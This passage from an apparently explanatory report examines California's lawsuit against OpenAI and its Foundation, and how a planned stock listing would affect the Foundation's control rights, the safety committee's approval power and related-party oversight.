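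The suit also suggests that the regular meetings haven't given the state what it needs. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office complained OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions" about the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. Under the California agreement, it had promised timely information about its operations, but the state still resorted to a subpoena and a lawsuit.

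Bonta could bring either claim against any business. Neither requires him to prove that the Foundation's directors neglected their duties or that the company broke the California agreement, which probably makes the case simpler. The state could therefore win without the court testing the Foundation's access or the committee's powers.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against the Foundation is awkward because he also protects its charitable assets, and any penalty it paid would come out of money for medical research or AI safety. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) and other press accounts attribute the alleged conduct to "OpenAI" without separating the charity from the business, so it is unclear what Bonta thinks the Foundation did wrong. The Florida Attorney General has also named the Foundation as a defendant, in a consumer-protection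 case. These suits give the Foundation's directors their own reason to supervise the company, because its failures can now cost the charity money.

### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August 2026 that the company aimed to list by 2027, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. A listing wouldn't end the Foundation's Class N rights, which last as long as it holds the stock. Anthropic's listing in October showed that investors will buy shares in a company whose board they can't choose.

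The risk comes from the preparations for a listing, because companies usually rewrite their charters before they list, and the banks selling the shares may prefer simpler terms. The Foundation would have to approve any change that created new shares with a vote on directors or that singled out its Class N stock for worse treatment. California would get 21 days' notice if a change materially reduced the Foundation's rights. A listing that left those rights intact probably wouldn't require notice, since selling ordinary shares to the public needn't change who controls the company. Not For Private Gain calls on the Foundation to publish any approval it gives.

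The safety committee's approval right is in a contract, so a new charter wouldn't remove it. But the two parties could amend the contract, and the nine directors who sit on both boards are a majority of the board that would have to agree. California would have to be notified before any material cut in the committee's authority, though the agreement sets no minimum notice period.

The Support and Services Agreement would also continue. US stock exchanges require a listed company's audit committee, or another independent body, to review dealings with related parties such as a controlling shareholder. If the Foundation asked for 10,000 chips for a year, worth about $263 million at $3 per chip-hour, the company's independent directors would probably have to review the request first. Public investors could read about it in the annual filings, and some might object to paying for it. Review and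 disclosure would slow large requests, but would also create a record of what the Foundation had asked for and received.

If the company were publicly traded and the safety committee held back an important model, the company might have to tell investors, so outsiders would learn about the committee's decision without waiting for a trial. Directors would also see the delay's effect on the share price within hours. Investors who lost money might sue, although the charter's rule that only the mission counts on safety matters would be a good defence.

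A listing would make it harder for other shareholders to remove directors if the two-thirds threshold counts every share, because many small investors never vote.

A listing would also make it harder to revisit the price the Foundation accepted in 2025. According to the Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta in May 2026 for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the listing, so that the nonprofit could receive whatever it was still owed. A correction before the listing would mostly affect staff, Microsoft and large funds, who knew the terms were in dispute. A later correction would also take value from people who had bought shares on the published terms, and a judge would be much more reluctant to order it.
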